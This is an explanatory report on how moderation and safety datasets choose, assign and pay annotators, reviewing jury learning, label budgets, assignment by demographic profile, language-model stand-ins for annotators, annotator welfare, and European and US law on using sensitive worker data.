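Jury learning makes the moderator decide openly whose judgement counts. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) trained a model on Kumar's data to predict how each annotator would rate a new comment. A moderator specifies the make-up of a 12-person jury by trait, for example six women and six men. The software draws 100 juries that fit the description, predicts every juror's rating, averages the ratings within each jury and takes the median of those averages.

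In a yes-or-no version with the invented 100 people, a moderator would have to seat ten women and two men on each jury before most juries called the reply hateful. The moderator would have to choose such a lopsided jury knowingly, whereas recruiting annotators for a majority label involves an equally consequential choice that perhaps nobody notices.

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators from Discord, Reddit and Twitch to compose juries, and could analyse the juries of 16. These juries had 2.9 times as many non-white jurors and 31.5 times as many non-binary jurors as juries matching the original dataset's annotators would have had. On average, they reached a different decision from a standard classifier on 13.6% of comments. Pairs of annotators disagreed about those comments 46% of the time, and about the rest 37% of the time, so the juries tended to change decisions on comments that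 were already more contentious.

The 13.6% doesn't measure the effect of diversity alone, because the juries also used a different model from the standard classifier to predict the ratings. When both systems predicted the average of the same ten annotators, the jury model's typical error was 0.27 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.41 for the standard classifier. Some decisions would therefore have changed even with the original mix of annotators. To isolate the effect of diversity, the researchers could have compared the moderators' juries with juries that mirrored the dataset, using the same model for both.

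The model's predictions also improved more with individual identity than with demographics. Its typical error in predicting one person's rating was 0.90 without any information about the person, 0.81 with demographics, and 0.61 with both demographics and the person's identity, so identity accounted for roughly two thirds of the improvement. Identity is useful for simulating annotators in the dataset, but the users of a new website are not in it. A "Black woman" on the jury is a prediction of how a particular Mechanical Turk worker would rate a comment, often based on about 20 labels.

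Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a moderator can leave the people a post attacks off the jury, or choose racist jurors and get a racist classifier. They also acknowledge that a platform could blame the simulated jury for decisions the platform is responsible for. They recommend publishing the jury's composition, which would at least let users object to it.

### How many labels does each post need?

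When opinion is split 60 to 40, the share observed among five annotators is typically off by about 22 percentage points. The error is about ten points with 25 annotators and about five with 100, because halving it takes four times as many people.

Narrow splits are common in some datasets. For *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data*, Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2023) collected 40 ratings for each of 990 chatbot conversations. In about a quarter of the conversations, the "safe" and "unsafe" votes each numbered between 15 and 25. Even at the widest of these splits, 25 to 15, a random panel of five of the raters would contradict the majority of the 40 about a quarter of the time.

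More annotators can't remove all the noise, because individual annotators also change their answers. Nineteen of the annotators took part twice, four months apart. Eleven of them changed at least ten answers, including one who changed 3,199.

Researchers disagree about whether to spend a fixed budget on more posts or on more labels per post. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) found in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* that even five to ten labels per item are too few for many common measures when testing whether one model is better than another. They also found that using fewer items, with as many as 100 labels each, can give more repeatable results.

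*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) shows that the number of labels needed depends on what the builder measures. The researchers simulated two models, one that matched the human ratings and one with 30% of its answers scrambled, and looked for the smallest number of labels needed to tell them apart reliably.

| Dataset | Scored against the majority label | Scored against the annotators' split |
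|---|---|---|
| DICES-350 | 5,000 labels, 40 per item | 1,000 labels, 100 per item |
| D3CODE | 10,000 labels, 100 per item | 1,000 labels, 100 per item |
| Kumar's comments | 2,500 labels, 1 per item | 1,000 labels, 20 per item |

Scoring against the split in annotators' labels needed fewer labels in total than scoring against majority labels for all three datasets, but more per item for DICES-350 and Kumar's comments. For Kumar's comments, one label per comment worked best for testing against majority labels. The simulation for those comments also accounted for the same people labelling a whole batch. Without this, 500 labels would have seemed enough instead of 2,500, so estimates for datasets organised like EXIST may also be too low if they ignore it.

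These numbers are only a rough guide. A test with 1,000 labels and 100 per item has only ten items, too few to cover every kind of abuse a moderation system should catch. Each comment in Kumar's dataset has only about five real ratings, so the researchers had to simulate a panel of 20 by drawing repeatedly from the same few people.

Other evidence favours spreading labels across more items. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) examines how well a few labels predict the judgement of a whole panel, using data on emotions and dialogue. The second additional label on an item improved the predictions only 32–38% as much as the first. Spreading labels across items produced better predictions than concentrating them on fewer items at all 15 budgets tested, and significantly better ones at 14. Homan and colleagues also cite a 2014 study by Lin and colleagues that recommends labelling more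 items once each for training data.

These findings conflict less than they seem, because training and testing require different numbers of labels per post. A classifier can learn from many posts with a few labels each, since annotators' individual quirks partly average out. A builder needs a smaller test set with many labels per post to check whether the classifier matches a divided community. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos estimate that 20 annotators per item are enough to study polarisation.

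Comparing groups on one post takes more annotators. A builder needs about 40 men and 40 women to have an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, that 30% of men and 60% of women object. Forty people in each of 12 cells would mean 480 labels for a single post. If the true rates were 45% and 55%, the builder would need about 390 people in each group. Most studies therefore estimate average differences over many posts, which can hide disagreements about particular ones.

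### Cost and token representation

DIVE's annotators earned $22.50 for rating about 50 images each, or about 45 cents per rating. All the ratings, including those the researchers later excluded, cost roughly $16,000. At the same rate, collecting as many ratings per post for 10,000 posts would cost about $160,000, compared with $22,500 for five labels per post. Text posts may take less time, but the ratio between the two costs would stay the same.

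*Who and What?* (2026) supports collecting many labels per item but warns that the cost could shut out research groups with little funding. It suggests reanalysing existing datasets and concentrating new labels on the kinds of items where annotators' traits matter. A dataset builder might, for example, get three labels for every post and add more wherever those three disagree. This would save a lot of money but miss some contentious posts, because three random annotators agree 28% of the time even when opinion is split 60 to 40.

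Small budgets also lead to token representation. If a panel of four men and one woman is reweighted to give men and women equal shares, her label counts for half the verdict, and the effective sample size falls from 5 to 3.2. With only one woman, the panel also can't show how much women differ from each other.

Even a full cell can represent a group badly. DIVE's "East Asian" category included people whom Prolific lists as Middle Eastern, and its "South Asian" category included Southeast Asians. Jury learning can run short of people even with a larger pool. Kumar's dataset has over 17,000 annotators, but Gordon and colleagues still had to drop about 4% of the moderators' juror descriptions because the moderators had asked for more people with particular combinations of traits than the dataset contained.

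### Which population should the pool mirror?

Quotas and weights both need target proportions, which can't be determined statistically. For the reply about interest rates, weighting the labels to match a finance forum with 10% women makes 33% of them hateful. The figure is 45% with equal shares of women and men, and 57% for a women's career network with 90% women. The labels are the same in all three cases, but only the weighting for the career network produces a majority for removal.

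DIVE's design gives each demographic cell the same number of annotators, so white annotators fill a fifth of the places, far less than their share of the American or British population. This helps researchers study smaller groups, but a simple average of the ratings would not estimate what either public thinks. The builder could reweight the ratings to match the population, though the smaller groups would then lose most of their influence on the combined label.

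The moderators in Gordon's study did not agree on a principle for choosing juries either. Thirteen mentioned diversity, equal representation or fairness, and ten gave priority to the groups attacked in the sample comments. Some gave both reasons, although the two can lead to very different juries. The 18 moderators were also a narrow group, with none older than 34 and 12 of them white.

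## Can each post be sent to the people best placed to judge it?

Quotas and weights set one mix of annotators for a whole dataset. Assignment by profile changes the mix from post to post, so more women judge posts that insult women and more Muslims judge posts that insult Muslims. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) distinguishes matching workers to types of task, such as sentiment analysis, from matching them to individual questions within a task. Moderation datasets need the second kind of matching because the relevant profile depends on the post.

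Random assignment often leaves out the people a post attacks. In *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks*, Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2026) analysed part of the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, a collection of labelled posts from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. In that part, Asian annotators had supplied only 621 of the 7,394 labels on posts about Asian people, or about 8%. If a dataset builder drew five annotators at random from such a pool for each post, 64% of the posts about Asian people would have no Asian annotator.

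### The procedure

A builder could assign posts by profile in five steps:

1. Detect the target group.
2. Predict whether annotators will disagree about the post.
3. Give every post a small mixed panel, for example two annotators from the target group and three from outside it.
4. Send contested posts to further annotators with a relevant profile.
5. Combine the labels by a rule written down in advance.

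The software would identify women as the target of the reply "Nobody needs a girl to explain interest rates" and might predict that annotators would disagree about it. Two women and three men would label it. If they disagreed, the dataset builder might ask ten more women, or ten people who know how journalists get harassed online. The final label would then depend on how much weight the rule for combining answers gives to the women's.

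### Whom is the post about?

The word "girl" identifies the target in that reply. "Another diversity hire explains inflation" doesn't name a group, so software that reads only the text can't tell whether it insults the journalist as a woman, as a member of an ethnic minority or as both. Even when the target is clear, the panel may not include anyone from the targeted group. If a post attacks Black women and the builder looks separately for Black annotators and for women, the panel could consist of Black men and white women.

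Gupta and colleagues trained a detector to recognise posts about four racial groups. It identified the target correctly for 87% of labels on posts about Black people, 82% for Latino people, 81% for Asian people and 77% for white people. When it was wrong, it most often mistook the other groups for white people. Of the labels on posts it classified as about white people, 39% were on posts about another group. Using the detector to assign posts would therefore send many attacks on minorities to white annotators.

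The detector may also be less accurate on new posts than those figures suggest. The published counts add up to the whole dataset, so they seem to include posts the detector was trained on. A simple safeguard is to ask the first five annotators whom the post is about and use their answers to choose the next ten.

### Which posts need more labels?

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 posts, of which 1,000 are contested. Giving every post 15 labels would take 150,000 labels. Giving every post five labels, and each contested post ten more, would take 60,000. At the 45 cents per rating that DIVE's annotators earned, the first approach would cost $67,500 and the second $27,000.

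The cheaper plan depends on the builder knowing which posts are contested. If a predictor picks 1,000 posts but misses 300 of the 1,000 contested ones, those 300 stay at five labels, and 3,000 labels go to posts that didn't need them.

The table compares several plans. In this illustration, opinion splits 60 to 40 on the contested posts and 90 to 10 on the rest, and all annotators come from the same population. The last column counts the contested posts whose majority label differs from that population's majority view.

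| Plan | Total labels | Contested posts with 15 labels | Contested posts mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five labels for every post | 50,000 | 0 | about 320 |
| Fifteen labels for every post | 150,000 | 1,000 | about 210 |
| Ten more for 1,000 posts, perfect predictor | 60,000 | 1,000 | about 210 |
| Ten more for 1,000 posts, predictor finds 70% | 60,000 | 700 | about 240 |
| Ten more after every three-to-two split | about 63,000 | about 580 | about 230 |

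Even the imperfect predictor achieves 70% of the benefit of labelling every post 15 times, with a tenth of the extra labels. But no plan brings errors below 210, because 15 people are still a small sample when opinion is so evenly divided.

Finding 70% of the contested posts with only 1,000 guesses is also difficult. Saakyan and colleagues trained two language models to pick out "culturally sensitive" posts, meaning those that only one of their four cultural quadrants would probably call unsafe. They used 485 such posts and 485 that every quadrant considered safe. The better model, Gemma-3-4B, reached an F1 of 0.72, compared with 0.67 for flagging every post.

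Half the posts in that test were sensitive, compared with about one in nine in the full dataset. Suppose the model finds 72% of the sensitive posts and wrongly picks 28% of the others, which would give an F1 of 0.72 on a balanced test. Among 10,000 posts, 1,000 of them sensitive, it would pick 720 sensitive posts and 2,520 others. Ten more labels for each would add 32,400 labels, bringing the total to 82,400. The true total might be higher, because the researchers left plainly unsafe posts out of this test, and the model tends to flag those too. A diverse pool must also label a few hundred posts before the model can learn anything.

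The method in the last row of the table needs no predictor. The builder collects five labels for each post and asks for ten more if they split three to two. This mislabels slightly fewer contested posts than using the 70% predictor, because the extra labels go to the posts with the closest first votes.

Noticing a disagreement between groups depends heavily on having a mixed first panel, though. If 60% of women and 10% of men would object to a post, a panel of five men would split three to two only 8% of the time, so the post would usually look uncontested. A panel of two women and three men would split that way 48% of the time.

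### Do people judge attacks on their own group differently?

Sending a post to members of the group it attacks changes the labels only if they judge such posts differently from other people. Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, using the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, with about 136,000 labels from some 8,500 annotators. For each of 29 traits, they compared how annotators with and without the trait labelled posts attacking people who have it.

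In-group and out-group annotators differed significantly for 16 of the 29 traits. In-group annotators flagged more hate in ten cases and less in six. Most differences were modest. When the two sides disagreed, the split was usually no more uneven than about 62 to 38. The imbalance was much larger for some groups, including transgender people, older people and Mormons.

Even these results may overstate the evidence. The researchers counted differences as significant at the 10% level rather than the usual 5%, and their test appears to treat labels as independent even though each annotator supplied about 17 of them. But some of the 13 traits without a significant difference had too few annotators for the test to detect a real one. The direction of the differences was also mixed in ModelCitizens.

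In *Just a strange pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) took the opposite approach and removed the content that showed an annotator's own identity. They analysed what appear to be DIVE's ratings of AI-generated images. Each annotator had scored harm to themselves and harm to others.

Annotators in every group tended to see more harm to others than to themselves, but the gap was wider for men (0.36 points) than for women (0.22), and wider for white annotators (0.34) than for Black annotators (0.14). The researchers suspected that women reacted more strongly because so many of the images were of women. When they removed 350 sexual and gender-related images, the difference between women's and men's gaps barely changed, from 0.155 to 0.140. When they removed 200 images about race and nationality, the difference between white and non-white annotators went from 0.071 to 0.074.

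Seeing content about their own group therefore doesn't explain why women and non-white annotators answered differently. This is evidence against the idea that a person's identity matters only for content about that identity. If women also rate violent images differently, a dataset builder who sends them only posts about women will miss those differences.

The result is weaker evidence about hate speech, because an image that shows a group doesn't necessarily attack it. The comparison also used the gap between two scores, not the harm scores themselves, so it doesn't directly test whether women's higher ratings depend on images of women. And it combined all non-white annotators, so an image of a Black man counted as showing an East Asian woman's identity.

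In the same scores, groups differed less about harm to others than about harm to themselves. Asking annotators how a post would affect other people may therefore bring the groups' averages closer without changing who labels which posts. This would be cheaper than choosing annotators by identity, but even if the averages were closer, the groups could still be worrying about different posts.

### Assigning work by demographics or by skill

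Some researchers have built systems that run parts of this procedure. *Rehumanized Crowdsourcing* (Barbosa and Chen, 2019) describes a system that lets the person posting a job choose a balanced workforce or one skewed towards certain groups. A builder could approximate assignment by profile with it, sorting the posts into batches by target and setting a different mix of workers for each batch. The builder would still need to know each post's target first.

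Diversity-aware annotation, which Parrish and colleagues proposed in 2024, aims to catch more of the harms that minority annotators flag. Flagging every post would catch all of them, so the method also has to keep false positives low. This approach makes the most sense where missing a harm is much worse than checking a harmless post.

Profiles can be based on cognitive skill instead of identity, as in *CrowdCog* (Hettiachchi, Van Berkel and colleagues, 2020). Mechanical Turk workers took short tests of attention, memory and mental flexibility. One was the Stroop test, in which a person might see the word "blue" in green letters and have to name the colour of the letters. The system used the scores to predict how accurately each worker would identify objects in paintings, count infected blood cells, transcribe handwriting and judge the sentiment of sentences. It then gave the worker a task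 on which it predicted more than 50% accuracy.

In the experiment, 574 workers completed 983 small units of work under five arrangements. They performed 5% to 20% better with assigned or recommended tasks than with generic or random assignment. The method needs no record of earlier work, so a builder can use it with people who have just joined a platform.

Only 63 of the 239 workers who started under direct assignment received a task. That is 26%, not the 35.8% the paper reports, which comes from dividing 63 by the 176 workers who received none. Most of those 176 left after a single unit with two tests, often too few for the system to make a prediction about every kind of task. The workers who stayed may have been more patient or careful than the rest, which could account for some of the improvement.

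All four tasks had known answers, and none involved hate speech. The closest was judging sentiment, which included sarcastic sentences such as "Absolutely adore it when my bus is late." Sarcasm was also the most common reason for disagreement in the disputed posts that Lee and colleagues examined. A skill test might therefore help a builder who wants annotators to understand posts or apply a written rule, but the builder can't use it to decide whose opinion should count when two people have understood a post equally well.

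### Profiles from past labels

Past labels show how people judge posts. *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* sorted the 348 annotators of EXIST's English tweets into three clusters based on how often each person called a tweet sexist, how often they agreed with the majority, and how evenly they split their answers between yes and no.

| Cluster | Annotators | Average share of tweets called sexist |
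|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 75 | 22% |
| Middle | 224 | 44% |
| Strict | 49 | 64% |

None of the recorded demographic traits significantly predicted which cluster an annotator belonged to. On Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), the highest value was 0.13, for ethnicity, and the values for gender and age were below 0.07. A dataset builder who wanted a lenient, a middling and a strict annotator on each panel could not get them by choosing people of different genders or ages.

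The boundaries between the clusters depend partly on the researchers' choices. For the 390 Spanish annotators, two clusters scored best on the usual statistical criterion, but the researchers chose three because two would have grouped some of the strictest people with some of the most lenient.

An annotator's cluster may also depend on which tweets they saw. Each panel of six labeled its own batch, so someone with an unusually sexist batch would look strict. If cluster membership were unrelated to the batch, about 43% of tweets should have had annotators from all three clusters. Only 30% did, which suggests that people with the same batch tended to land in the same cluster, though with only 58 batches, chance could explain some of the difference. A dataset builder can avoid this problem by having all annotators label the same trial posts first.

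These profiles also contain only two separate facts about each person: how strict they are and how closely they follow the majority. How evenly someone divides their answers adds nothing, because it follows directly from how often they say yes. The two facts are enough to avoid a panel of six strict people, but not to identify who would understand a coded insult to Jewish people. Building a separate profile for each of eight target groups, with 50 trial posts per group, would require 400 labels from each annotator before the real work began.

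### Combining the labels

Sending contested posts to the target group causes a problem when the builder adds up the labels. Suppose that, as in the earlier invented figures, 70% of women and 30% of men would call the interest-rate reply hateful. The first panel has two women and three men, and the builder then asks ten more women. Twelve of the 15 annotators are now women, so in a simple count, 62% of the labels would be "hateful" on average. Posts that weren't sent to extra annotators would still have labels from two women and three men. The builder would be applying one standard to contested posts and another to the rest, perhaps without intending to.

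A stated rule prevents this by fixing each group's influence, however many of its members answered:

| Rule | Weight for women | Weight for men | Share calling the reply hateful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count all 15 labels equally | 80% | 20% | 62% |
| Only the target group decides | 100% | 0% | 70% |
| Both groups count equally | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Match a forum with 10% women | 10% | 90% | 34% |

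Gupta and colleagues built such a rule into a classifier, called SAJ-MTL. The classifier predicts how annotators from each group would label a post about a given target, and then combines the predictions:

chance that a post about target *t* is toxic = sum over annotator groups *a* of *π*(*a*, *t*) × predicted chance that group *a* calls it toxic.

The weights *π* add up to 1 for each target. A platform can change them without retraining the classifier, for instance to give Asian annotators more influence on posts about Asian people. As with jury learning, this choice can be abused, and the researchers warn that a platform could use the weights to favour groups that are already privileged.

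The classifier makes its predictions by combining a representation of the text with one component for the annotator's group and another for the target group. Four annotator groups and four target groups need eight components, whereas a separate component for every pair would require 16. With 20 groups on each side, this design would need 40 components instead of 400. Sharing components across pairs helps with rare pairs, because the classifier doesn't have to learn a separate component from the 621 labels that Asian annotators gave to posts about Asian people.

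The researchers tested the version of SAJ-MTL in which only the target group's predictions count. Its F1, averaged over the groups, was 0.65. A model that received the annotator's group as extra words in the text scored 0.55, and one given only the target group scored 0.49. SAJ-MTL's recall, the share of toxic posts it caught, was also more even across groups, differing by at most 0.17, compared with 0.23 and 0.29 for the other two models.

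SAJ-MTL still caught only 70% of the posts about Black people that Black annotators called toxic, and only 53% of the posts about Asian people that Asian annotators called toxic. Those figures assume that people have already identified which group each post targets. When the researchers used their detector instead, the average F1 fell from 0.65 to 0.59 and the largest gap in recall between groups grew from 0.17 to 0.20. The other two models also got worse, and SAJ-MTL remained ahead of them.

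The model given only the target was at a disadvantage, because it was trained on everyone's labels and then scored against those of the target group. A closer comparison would be a simple classifier trained only on in-group labels, which the researchers don't report. The estimates for small groups are also uncertain, because only about a fifth of the posts were used for testing. That test set has roughly 124 labels from Asian annotators on posts about Asian people.

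### Can language models stand in for missing annotators?

If in-group annotators are scarce, a dataset builder might use a language model to simulate them. Giorgi and colleagues tested this by repeating their analysis with simulated annotators. For each label in the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, they gave a model called Solar the annotator's traits, such as age, race, religion and income, and prompted it to label the same post.

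The traits hardly affected the model's answers. The researchers looked at 1,950 combinations of an annotator trait and a target trait, such as Christian annotators and bisexual targets. Having the annotator trait made a significant difference to the labels in 900 combinations for human annotators, but in only 65 for simulated ones.

When the traits did affect the model, the effect rarely resembled the one in people. In 36 combinations, both people and the model showed a significant difference, but the strength and direction of those differences were barely correlated (−0.105), so the human group's leaning was almost no help in predicting the model's. Three other models gave similar results. Ten simulated Asian women would therefore mostly repeat the model's usual answer, and their agreement could make a contested post look settled.

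All four models were small (11 billion parameters or fewer) and date from 2024 or earlier. Saakyan and colleagues tried somewhat newer ones. They prompted Gemini-3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano to answer as people from each cultural quadrant, and trained two other models on human ratings. Each model predicted whether most people in a quadrant would call an item unsafe.

The models did better than always answering "unsafe" on two of the three datasets, but not consistently on D3CODE, the only one with ratings from all four quadrants. On D3CODE, no model clearly beat that baseline for the secular, survival quadrant or the traditional, self-expression quadrant. The researchers conclude that such models should not replace human raters, though they can help choose which items people should label. They tested only small models, so the strongest current models might do better.

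Training a model on people's labels works better than giving it a persona description, at least for imitating how strict people are. The EXIST researchers compared the two methods using OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. Three copies of the model, given descriptions of the three clusters, matched the clusters' majority labels with an average F1 of 63 out of 100. Copies trained on each cluster's labels reached about 80.

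The training method mattered too. Some copies were trained further only on tweets where the clusters disagreed, and these exaggerated the differences between the clusters. The lenient copy labeled 1.5% of tweets sexist, compared with 21.5% for the people it represented, and the strict copy labeled 95.3% sexist, compared with 63.5%. Adding tweets on which the clusters agreed moved the copies' rates closer to those of the people they represented, to 22.8% and 55.0%.

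The researchers suggest using the trained copies to find contested tweets and sending those to a person. The most accurate team disagreed on 44% of the test tweets. At that rate, a builder with 10,000 posts would have to send about 4,400 to people, far more than the tenth allowed in the budget above.

The trained copies also don't solve the shortage of annotators. They learned from tweets that already had labels from six people each, and on many of those tweets only one or two of the six belonged to the lenient or the strict cluster. A builder who has no labels from Asian women can't train a copy to simulate their judgments.

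## What does selection ask of the workers, and is it lawful?

If language models can't supply Asian women's judgements, a dataset builder who wants them has to hire Asian women, and few may be available. Restricting a task to Asian women also changes who gets paid for reading abusive content.

In the earlier example of a job with 10,000 posts, admitting only 50 of the 500 workers raised each admitted worker's share from 100 labels to 1,000. At DIVE's rate of 45 cents per rating, those 50 would earn $450 each instead of $45, and the other 450 would earn nothing. If 30% of the posts were abusive, each of the 50 would also read 300 abusive posts instead of 30.

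### Who loses work

Losing $45 once is a small harm, but the harm grows if many clients want the same trait, because the same people then lose out repeatedly. All nine workers whom Hettiachchi and colleagues interviewed used Mechanical Turk mainly for the money. Selecting by beliefs instead of gender would also exclude many workers. Keeping only the left-leaning workers in that study's main experiment would have removed 70 of 109. Nobody seems to have estimated how much income workers lose to demographic filters.

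Selection can also shut out the minorities it is meant to include. Goyal and colleagues asked the company that supplied annotators for their three pools to limit overlap between the groups. African Americans could make up at most 20.1% of the LGBTQ pool, and LGBTQ people at most 6.75% of the African American pool. Each limit was 1.5 times the group's share of the US population. An African American lesbian could have been turned away from both pools if these limits had been reached, and the control pool excluded her by definition. The study also excluded everyone over 35.

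Their design did give each group the same amount of paid work, though, because each pool labelled the same 25,500 comments and produced 127,500 labels. A builder who recruits only one group gives the others no work.

### What labelling abuse does to people

Two surveys of annotators produced very different results. For *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), researchers asked people labelling toxic text, after their first 100 labels and then about every two hours and 45 minutes, whether the task hurt their well-being more than similar work without such language. In their most negative answers, 30.2% of annotators said "much more", 32.1% "a bit more", 26.4% "the same" and 11.3% "less". Those percentages fit a group of 53 people, so the 62% who reported more harm could easily be off by 13 points.

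In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), a study of chatbot behaviour, respondents reported a worse effect than from similar tasks in only 12 of 533 completed surveys (2.3%). The researchers found the contrast surprising. They suggest that mixing harmful with harmless material and letting people skip tasks helped, but they didn't test this. Someone who skips a task may also have already read the harmful text.

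The counting method probably explains part of the gap. Suppose ten annotators each answer a survey ten times, and six of them report harm once each. Counting people by their worst answer gives a harm rate of 60%, but counting surveys gives 6%. People who found the work upsetting may also have left early and filled in fewer surveys.

*HateBuffer* (2025) tested whether hiding the target of a hateful comment or paraphrasing its insults protects moderators. Of the participants who saw paraphrased insults, 75% agreed that this protected them emotionally, compared with 45% of those who saw comments with the target hidden. But every group, including the unprotected control group, felt more negative emotion and fatigue after moderating. Some of that increase could be ordinary tiredness, because no group did a neutral task for comparison.

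The protected groups also rated the hate speech as less severe, which is a serious drawback for label collection. Hiding the target would especially defeat the purpose of using in-group annotators, because they could no longer tell that a post was about them.

None of these results compares in-group with out-group annotators, so it remains unknown whether abuse of their own group harms annotators more, though there are reasons to expect it. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) cites research linking constant exposure to hate speech with low self-esteem and symptoms of trauma, but found no earlier work on the effects on annotators. DIVE comes closest to a comparison, because women rated its images as more harmful to themselves than men did. However, these ratings are for single images and don't measure how annotators feel after a day of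 viewing them.

The usual advice is to limit exposure. *NLP for Counterspeech against Hate* (2024) recommends explaining the social purpose of the research to annotators, giving them regular breaks, holding meetings where they can raise problems, and limiting their work to three hours a day. At 20 seconds per post, three hours is 540 posts. The paper calls such precautions "enough" to protect annotators' mental health, which is far more confident than the surveys justify. *Building Arabic NLP from the Ground Up* (2026) also recommends opt-outs, mental health resources, and spreading difficult tasks across a team instead of concentrating them on a few people. Demographic selection tends to concentrate these tasks, particularly when the group is small.

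### The safeguards in the three-pool study

Goyal and colleagues took more care than many dataset builders over how much abuse their annotators read. They used Perspective to control it, drawing 30% of the comments from those scoring above 0.6 and the rest from below. They describe this as a limit, but it also set a minimum share of high-scoring comments. A purely random sample might have been milder, since the crowd that first labelled Civil Comments called only about 8% of the comments toxic.

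The score also missed some of what the in-group annotators found toxic. The paper prints five comments that at least four of five in-group annotators called toxic but few or no control annotators did. Perspective scored three of them below 0.6, so they counted towards the supposedly safe 70%. One was the complaint that a news story hadn't mentioned the killer was black, which scored 0.38. These examples show that a filter can overlook insults to a group and so fail to protect the annotators recruited to notice them. The researchers chose the examples because the pools disagreed so strongly, so the examples don't show how often this happened.

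The supplier kept the identity data and sent the researchers labels with codes in place of names. Fewer people could therefore connect a name with a sexual orientation, but the supplier still could. The researchers also published every individual label, sorted by pool. Anyone who matched a code to a person in the LGBTQ pool would learn that the person was LGBTQ.

Annotators knew that they had been assigned to their pool because of their identity and that their labels were for research. Informed consent requires telling them this, but knowing it may have influenced their labels. The supplier assured the researchers that everyone earned at least the local minimum wage, which is a low standard for distressing work.

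Finally, annotators could use a chat room to discuss the task and support each other. A chat room doesn't replace counselling, and people who discuss comments there may stop labelling independently. None of these measures shows whether the work harmed anyone. The researchers could have found out by repeating a well-being survey in all three pools, which would also have supplied the missing comparison between in-group and out-group annotators.

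### European data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to dataset builders established in the EU, wherever their annotators live. Article 9 prohibits using certain categories of sensitive data unless an exception applies. *What is special category data?*, a guide from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, lists these categories as race or ethnicity, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, union membership, health, sex life, sexual orientation, genetic data, and biometric data used to identify someone.

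The UK's version, *Article 9 Processing of special categories of personal data*, has the same list. Gender and nationality aren't on it, so a builder faces fewer legal obstacles when asking for women than when asking for Black, gay or left-leaning annotators. The law therefore places the fewest restrictions on selecting by gender, which has been the least informative trait about how people label. Country of birth isn't listed either, but it can be a clue to ethnic origin, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that the rules also cover data that indirectly reveal a sensitive trait.

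The most practical exception is explicit consent. Consent must be freely given, which is doubtful if a worker badly needs the money, and the worker can withdraw it later. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *GDPR Article 9*, a summary of the rules, also lists an exception for research and statistics. That exception needs a basis in EU or national law, and it fits a university study better than routine labelling for a commercial product.

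In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a change to the GDPR, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, that would allow some use of sensitive data in developing AI. But the Council of the EU's *Presidency discussion note* (2026) explains that this exception should apply only where the developer "does not aim to process" such data and some gets in anyway. A dataset builder who asks annotators about their ethnicity aims to process it, so the change wouldn't help.

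These changes are not yet law. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, but negotiations have to wait for the European Parliament to settle its own, White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The member states rejected a narrower definition of personal data that could have made it easier to argue that labels with coded identities fall outside the GDPR. In mid-November, the German news site Netzpolitik's coverage page, *Digitaler Omnibus*, still described the GDPR changes as planned.

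### Using sensitive data to find bias

The EU's AI Act, by contrast, has already changed. Article 10(5) originally let providers of "high-risk" AI systems use sensitive data to detect and correct bias. High-risk systems include those for hiring and for deciding who gets public benefits, but not ordinary content moderation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* replaced Article 10(5) with a new Article 4a, which has been in force since 27 July 2026 and extends the permission to providers and users of other AI systems.

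The permission covers only use that is "strictly necessary" to deal with bias that could endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The developer has to show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must also restrict access, protect the data, for example by replacing names with codes, keep them from other parties, delete them when the bias has been corrected, and record why it needed them. The second part of the article does not oblige a moderation company to look for bias.

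Article 4a fits testing a classifier better than recruiting annotators. A company could plausibly need to know which users are gay to check whether its classifier wrongly removes their posts more often. It would be harder to show that only gay annotators could produce suitable training labels. In ModelCitizens, for example, a model trained on combined in-group and out-group labels did almost as well as one trained on in-group labels alone. It is also awkward to keep the data from other parties when a platform recruits the workers, a supplier manages them and someone else builds the dataset. No court appears to have ruled on how the new article applies to annotators.

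A separate law, the EU's Platform Work Directive, restricts platforms' use of automated systems. *Directive Summary Platform Work Directive* (2024), published by Equinet, a network of European equality bodies, says platforms may not use these systems to process, among other data, personal data to infer a worker's ethnicity, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation. This applies to both employees and self-employed workers. Taylor Wessing (2024), a law firm, adds that workers' consent does not lift the ban. The rules apply from 2 December 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert.

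The ban could affect assignment by profile. Software that infers annotators' politics from their past labels and uses the result to assign them posts would be hard to defend. The case is less clear for a filter based on workers' self-reported ethnicity, because the platform isn't inferring anything. The rules are only days old, so courts have had no chance to decide.

### Does discrimination law protect self-employed annotators?

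Crowd platforms usually treat workers as independent contractors. In the United States, this excludes them from Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law against workplace discrimination, which protects employees. Some local laws also cover freelancers, including New York City's since 2020.

Race is different because a federal law from 1866, known as Section 1981, forbids racial discrimination in making any contract, including one with a contractor. It protects white people too, and covers ancestry and ethnicity but not gender. In 2024 a federal appeals court applied it to Fearless Fund, an investment firm that ran a $20,000 grant contest open only to businesses owned by Black women. The court found that the contest probably broke the law and blocked it while the case continued. The parties then settled, so there was no final judgment. A paid labelling task open only to Black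 workers looks similar enough to be legally risky, but no court seems to have ruled on one.

A builder may also be dealing with employees without realising it. Goyal and colleagues write that their supplier employed the annotators. If the annotators were legally employees, Title VII would have applied. It lets employers require a particular sex, religion or national origin where the job truly needs it, but has no such exception for race. Another federal law protects employees aged 40 and over, and an upper age limit of 35 would exclude all of them.

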